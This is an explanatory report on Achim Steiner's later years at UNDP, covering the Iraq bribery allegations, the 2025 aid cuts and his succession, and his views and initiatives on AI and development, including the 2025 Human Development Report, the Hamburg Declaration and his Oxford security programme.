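Perhaps the most pointed criticism of Steiner's strategy came from UNDP's Independent Evaluation Office. UNDP was best known for its work on governance, such as elections, courts and public administration, and the office thought that expanding into digitalisation and finance had sometimes diluted that focus and made UNDP's purpose less clear to outsiders. But it also considered the three enablers essential to keeping UNDP relevant. These views are compatible if the digital work is mostly about running a government better, as it was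 with civil registries, but harder to reconcile where UNDP was competing with specialised agencies and companies that knew more about the technology.

The office also faulted some of the internal changes. Staff got too little training in Quantum, the new finance and personnel system, and managers used short-term contracts for ongoing work, which made it harder to keep people.

### The allegations in Iraq

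The most damaging press reports of Steiner's tenure alleged corruption in UNDP's Funding Facility for Stabilization in Iraq, which repaired infrastructure and restored services in areas that Islamic State had held. International donors had given the facility $1.5 billion. The Guardian published the allegations in January 2024. The New Arab's *Iraq to officially investigate UNDP bribery allegations made by The Guardian* summarised the central claim, that UN staff had demanded bribes of up to 15% on contracts. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Suspicion of irregularities in relation to UNDP Funding Facility for Stabilization's activities* (2025), The Guardian also alleged unapproved subcontracting and poor management of results, but named no individuals, projects or locations.

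UNDP promised to look into the allegations urgently. In its *Statement on Iraq* (2024), a spokesperson said that "zero tolerance does not mean zero risk" and described existing controls, including annual project audits for 2019–2022 that covered more than $1 billion of spending. The audit and investigation office had assigned an investigator to the facility and processed more than 130 cases over eight years. UNDP also defended the programme's record of more than 3,600 completed projects and said it had enabled almost five million displaced people to return home.

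The audit office then investigated high-risk projects from the previous three years. UNDP told donors that it had found no irregularities and no financial loss. Denmark, which had given about 356 million kroner, closed its case in July 2025, noting that UNDP had tightened some of its monitoring and procurement rules.

The investigation did not substantiate the bribery claims, but it did not fully answer them either. UNDP's own office carried it out, and it covered only three years of a programme that had begun in 2015. Allegations without names or places are also hard to prove or rule out. The claims concerned staff in Iraq, and nobody accused Steiner himself, but they bore on his argument that donors needed UNDP because it could account for money in dangerous places.

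### The cuts of 2025 and the succession

Early in 2025 the Trump administration ordered some American-funded aid projects to stop work and ended others. In *UNDP's Achim Steiner on the 'chronic erosion' of development* (Saldinger, 2025), Steiner said these decisions had affected about 100 UNDP programmes and disrupted supplies of HIV medicines. He did not think they had fundamentally changed UNDP's work, because the United States paid for a limited part of it. He was more worried about the long decline in development finance. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that major donors cut their aid by more than 23% in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record.

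In his farewell address, Steiner said he expected core funding to fall below 10% of all contributions to UNDP for the first time in 2025. But he had found other money. In 2024, 94 developing countries put $1.2 billion of their own resources through UNDP's programmes in their countries, which made it less dependent on a few rich governments. However, a government that pays for a programme expects to get that programme, so this money could not easily support experiments like the labs or the first $25,000 in Mauritius.

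Steiner warned the board in June that UNDP would be lucky to receive $450 million in core funding in 2026, and that it would have to close offices, end programmes and let staff go. At the same meeting, he presented a draft strategic plan for 2026–2029 that still kept digital technology as a priority and added AI to it.

He left in the middle of the month. Asked about his legacy, he told Eco-Business in *'Saying development doesn't work is a ridiculous claim'* that he was leaving behind an agency that was "future smart, future ready" and would survive the difficult times. His deputy, Haoliang Xu, ran UNDP as acting Administrator until Alexander De Croo, a former prime minister of Belgium, took over.

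De Croo has kept some of Steiner's programmes going. In *Statement by Alexander De Croo, Administrator UN Development Programme*, De Croo (2026) said that the Climate Promise, which UNDP launched in 2019 to help with national climate plans, was supporting 150 countries. But UNDP may not keep its present form, because in 2026 the UN was assessing whether to merge it with UNOPS, the UN's project-management agency (UNDP/UNFPA/UNOPS Executive Board, 2026).

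## What has Steiner said and done about AI, at UNDP and since?

When Steiner left Oxford for UNDP in 2017, he mentioned artificial intelligence without saying what he expected from it. He was more specific on 25 September 2018, at a UNDP event in New York called "Curse or Cure". According to UNDP's *Digital revolution can unlock prosperity with right policy mix* (2018), he hoped AI would help doctors make better diagnoses. He also cited research suggesting that about 15% of the world's workers, some 400 million people, could lose their jobs to AI and automation. He said new technology would not "automatically lead to prosperity" and governments would need new policies for everyone to benefit. Steiner moderated the discussion, and IISD (2018) reported that the participants wanted regulation of new technologies and changes to education.

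He was still making much the same argument seven years later. In the meantime, other people at UNDP also spoke and wrote about AI, and their words are easily mistaken for his. An unsigned blog post, UNDP's *Technological change raises the stakes for action to leave no one behind* (2018), warned of a "great divergence" between countries. It cited estimates that AI could add up to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with 70% of the gains going to North America and China. UNDP's *2021 Tsinghua University International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum* (2021) is the text of a keynote speech in Beijing, which argued that AI could "scale up bias and exclusion" and called for international cooperation on rules. It names no speaker, but UNDP's *Tsinghua AI Forum* (2021) attributes the same words to Haoliang Xu, then UNDP's policy director and later its acting Administrator.

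Steiner sounded more ambitious by October 2024. In UNDP's *Global collective action platform for Responsible AI for Sustainable Development* (2024), he called AI "an unprecedented opportunity to reimagine development" and said the aim was "not just to keep up with change, but to lead it". This was a press release for a new initiative, so one would expect some enthusiasm. He was more careful in his longest statement on AI, the foreword to the 2025 Human Development Report.

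### The 2025 Human Development Report

UNDP published *A matter of choice* on 6 May 2025, about six weeks before Steiner left. Pedro Conceição, who directs UNDP's Human Development Report Office, was the lead author, and his advisers included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Steiner signed only the foreword, and the report carries the usual disclaimer that its findings are not UNDP's official position.

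The report's index combines life expectancy, years of schooling and income per person. UNDP projected that the index would rise less in 2024 than in any year since 1990, apart from the crisis years of 2020 and 2021. Progress had stalled in every region, according to UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), and the gap between the countries with the lowest and highest scores had widened for the fourth year in a row. Steiner warned that if such slow progress became normal, the world could reach a very high level of development decades after the expected date of 2030.

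UNDP blamed debt, trade tensions and the rise of industries that create few jobs. If these had closed off the older routes out of poverty, poor countries needed new ones, and Conceição's team thought AI might provide some. They also surveyed people about it:

| Response | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Think their job could be automated | All | Half |
| Expect AI to affect their employment positively | All | Six in ten |
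| Fear that AI could lead to job losses | All | 13% |
| Already use AI | All | About one in five |
| Expect AI to increase their productivity | Low- and medium-development countries | 70% |
| Expect to use AI in education, health or work within a year | Low- and medium-development countries | Two thirds |

UNDP's announcement gave no sample size, list of countries or wording of the questions, so it is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. Half of the respondents thought a machine could do their job, yet only 13% feared job losses, which is strange. Both answers make sense if people expect AI to take over part of their work and leave them with something better to do, but some respondents may not have thought it through. The survey also measured hopes, and people in poor countries may well expect to use AI within a year but then lack reliable electricity.

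#### The argument from choice

*A matter of choice*, by Conceição's team, argues that people's decisions about which AI systems to build, where to use them and for whose benefit matter more than AI's abilities. Many predictions instead start with what AI will be able to do and treat the social effects as a consequence. The report also argues that the fear of AI replacing people treats a person as a bundle of tasks. Humans and machines are good at different things, so a society can choose to develop AI that helps people do more.

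They recommended action in three areas. Governments and companies should build an economy in which people work with AI rather than compete against it. People should keep control over AI from its design to its use. Countries should modernise their schools and health systems.

A worker is more than a list of tasks, but an employer may be paying only for the tasks. The case for humans and machines working together also depends on AI remaining worse than people at some valuable things, which becomes less certain as AI improves.

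Steiner repeated the argument in his foreword and called both utopian and dystopian predictions about the distant future disempowering and "profoundly misleading". He compared AI to a mirror that reflects and amplifies the inequalities of the societies that make it, and said it would "only entrench" injustice further if those societies did nothing about it.

He also warned against expecting too much of AI. He wrote that the tempting belief that AI alone could solve the problems of development "invites complacency", and that many crises persisted because people had failed to act on solutions they already had. This point is unusual in the foreword to a report that presents AI as a way to restart development, and it is probably the most useful thing he has written on the subject.

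#### Is it too optimistic?

The UN's own news service found the report "strikingly upbeat" about AI, in UN Geneva's *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development*. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, accused UNDP of ignoring the evidence about who gains from new technology, in *UN reports slowing human development and growing inequality* (2025). It pointed out that 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and that automation had cut call-centre jobs in Kenyan telecommunications by 13% in two years.

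One can take WSWS's objection seriously without agreeing with its solution, which is for the working class to seize power. The Center for Global Development, a mainstream think tank, makes a similar case. Earlier waves of technology benefited rich countries much more than others, and those countries again have better digital infrastructure, more resources for developing AI and more advanced data systems. The Center argues that without deliberate policy, AI may leave poorer countries further behind.

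UNDP partly answers this in the report, which says that closing gaps in electricity and internet access is more urgent than ever, and that access will not be enough if AI fails to make people better at what they do. In his foreword, Steiner also accepts that AI will make inequality worse if nobody acts. So it is unfair to say that UNDP and Steiner thought AI would fix poverty by itself.

Steiner wrote that "we" must choose, but that "we" includes people with very unequal power over AI. According to UN Geneva's summary, the United States received $70.2 billion of AI investment in 2024, the largest share of any country, and it hosts about half of the world's data centres. Most large models also come from American organisations. A government in a poor country can decide how its schools and clinics use AI, if it has the money, but it has little influence over what companies build.

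In December 2025, after Steiner had left, UNDP launched *The Next Great Divergence*, a report on Asia and the Pacific that focused on this danger. The report, summarised in UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025), warned that countries were starting from such unequal positions that unmanaged AI could reverse decades of progress. It recommended remedies similar to the global report's, including better governance and infrastructure, but put much more stress on what would happen to countries that did not get them.

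### The Hamburg Declaration

Under Steiner, UNDP's main diplomatic initiative on AI tried to get governments and companies to commit to better choices about it. UNDP and Germany's development ministry (BMZ) started the initiative at the first Hamburg Sustainability Conference in October 2024. They adopted joint principles, opened a public register of AI projects that support the SDGs, and promised a declaration for the following year.

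They then consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. One consultation took place in Paris during the AI Action Summit, an international conference in February 2025. BMZ's *AI Action Summit Side Event* (2025) invited participants to help shape the text. On 2 June 2025, at the second Hamburg conference, UNDP, BMZ and more than 40 others endorsed the resulting text, according to IISD's *Governments, stakeholders endorse responsible AI for SDGs*.

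The text follows the five headings of the UN's 2030 Agenda. UNDP's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2025) and UNDP's *Hamburg Declaration on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describe the main promises:

- **People:** uphold human rights, include marginalised groups, and give more women and girls access to AI education.
- **Planet:** use AI to protect the climate and environment, and make AI systems use resources more efficiently.
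- **Prosperity:** support local AI developers, skills and fairer access to AI infrastructure.
- **Peace:** protect reliable information and prevent the use of AI for disinformation, social division or online harm.
- **Partnerships:** work together, share data openly and treat AI as a global public good.

Steiner said at the launch that AI's potential "remains unrealized for most developing countries" and called the Declaration a crucial commitment. But it is voluntary, and nobody can penalise an endorser that does nothing. Endorsers can set specific goals, such as a number of people to train. According to UNDP's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), the June 2026 conference would review their progress, with questions including "Which companies have delivered?"

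UNDP and BMZ's *One Year of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI* (2026) did not really answer that, because it relied on voluntary contributions from 13 of the 58 endorsers at the time, who reported their own results. Endorsers with nothing to show had little reason to take part.

Some of the reported work was substantial. FAIR Forward, a German programme, had trained more than 256,000 people in Africa and Asia and supported 91 open datasets. The East African Community, a regional bloc, had trained 320 policymakers. GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, had extended its AI work to 61 African languages. UNICEF reported that AI-supported immunisation efforts had reached 270,000 children. But UNDP and BMZ did not try to separate what people did because of the Declaration from what they would have done anyway. Germany, for example, had been funding AI projects in developing countries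 since 2019.

UNDP and BMZ were more candid about the gaps. They said computing power remained unevenly distributed, officials' skills lagged behind the technology, and many governments had adopted principles without working out how to apply them. They also said the many organisations involved risked duplicating one another's work. When participants discussed the review in Hamburg, Lacina Koné of Smart Africa called for new ways to finance AI that African countries control, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29–30 June 2026* (2026).

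A bigger weakness is who endorsed the Declaration. Tata Consultancy Services and the German AI company Aleph Alpha did, but OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not. Eight national governments endorsed it through their ministries. Brazil's is the only one from the Global South, although the East African Community and Smart Africa also signed. Neither the United States nor China did. The Declaration may well improve how aid agencies use AI, but the companies and governments with the most influence over the technology have not even nominally committed to it.

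### The AI Hub and UNDP's own use of AI

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, which UNDP runs with Italy's industry ministry and which the G7 has endorsed, deals with a more practical problem. Few developers in Africa can get the large amounts of computing power needed to train and run AI models. UNDP's policy director, Marcos Neto, gave the speech when the Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025, days after Steiner had left UNDP. In *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*, Neto (2025) said that Africa had less than 2% of the world's data-centre capacity and that only 5% of African AI innovators had the computing power they needed.

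The Hub advises developers on preparing their projects, helps them get computing time, and supports entrepreneurs building data centres and other infrastructure. It also started a coalition to expand computing in Africa and published a study of the market. UNDP and BMZ reported that by June 2026 the Hub had "mobilized" 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. It had also supported 54 innovators and started more than 65 collaborations, and it had 18 partner countries.

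The GPU figure equals about 170 chips running nonstop for a year, or roughly 28,000 hours for each innovator if shared equally. That could be very useful to a small company adapting an existing model to a local language, but it will not do much about Africa's overall computing shortage. UNDP and BMZ did not say how many of the hours developers had used or what they had made with them.

UNDP has itself used AI for some years, though the examples it has published are fairly small. In January 2018, UNDP's *Artificial intelligence and the future of our work* (2018) announced a tool built with IBM Research to save time in development planning. Xu's Beijing speech mentioned a chatbot that gave out health information in China, a system for tracking forest fires in Ukraine, and a quicker way of estimating poverty in the Philippines from maps and household surveys. UNDP's iVerify tool helps countries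 deal with false information and hate speech, especially around elections. Kenya, Honduras and Zambia were among the countries that had used it, according to UNDP's *Ensuring positive, people-focused futures through AI* (2024). A graphic designer used AI to make the cover of the 2025 Human Development Report.

### AI as a security risk

Steiner stayed close to this work after leaving UNDP. In October 2025 he became chair of the Hamburg Sustainability Conference and, as MyJoyOnline reported, of the council that oversees it. UNDP is one of the conference's four founders. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz appointed him to the German Council for Sustainable Development, according to the council's profile of him. In February, Table.Media's *Achim Steiner takes over as chair of the Agora Verkehrswende Council* (2026) announced his post as council chair at a German think tank on cleaner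 transport.

His main new project is directing the Programme on Security Futures at the Oxford Martin School. The programme argues that governments think about security too narrowly. In 2024 they spent a record sum of more than $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, but remained poorly prepared for pandemics, climate change and digital threats. According to the school's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Security Futures*, Covid-19 killed more than seven million people and cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion.

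At UNDP, Steiner had mostly discussed AI as a question of jobs and inequality. The Oxford programme also treats it as a security risk, partly because of its effect on public debate. Social media already rewards outrage, and AI makes it harder to tell what is real. This makes it easier for politicians and companies to exploit people's fears, and frightened people are less willing to support cooperation with other countries. Countries need to cooperate to contain a pandemic or slow climate change, so disinformation can make those risks worse.

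In a 2026 Oxford Martin School interview, *Rethinking security in an interconnected age*, Steiner chose climate, health, and digital and emerging technologies as three areas for closer study. Among the technological risks, he mentioned polarisation on social media, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that raise questions of "governance, accountability and control". He said that an attack on one country's computers could quickly spread through financial or energy systems elsewhere, and that no country could manage such risks alone.

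When the interviewer asked which risk worried him most, Steiner said he was "wary of ranking risks", since a danger that threatens people's survival in one country may matter much less elsewhere. Even a slight shift in rainfall may force communities in the Sahel to leave land they have lived on for centuries. In Britain the greater threat is short bursts of very heavy rain, which damage infrastructure. He thought the more important change was that risks had become so connected, and that governments should improve their general ability to cope with them.

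This is a good reason not to impose one country's list on everybody else. It applies less well to dangers that could reach everyone, such as the pandemics that he said could now "circle the globe in days". Governments also have limited budgets, so they have to put some risks ahead of others, even if they never publish a ranking. Steiner's programme will face a similar problem if it tries to get them to move money or attention away from defence.

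The programme plans to compare national security strategies from around the world and develop scenarios of how security might change. Over three years, it also plans to build a "Security Futures Lab", a platform for working with partners and the public on five continents. Steiner wants more people, especially the young, to join the debate because he thinks frightened citizens tend to leave security decisions to elites.

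In June 2026 Steiner chaired the Hamburg conference for the first time. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, he talked about investment in renewable energy and green transport at the opening session and urged participants to produce practical results. Searches found no statement by him on loss of control over AI, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on superintelligence.
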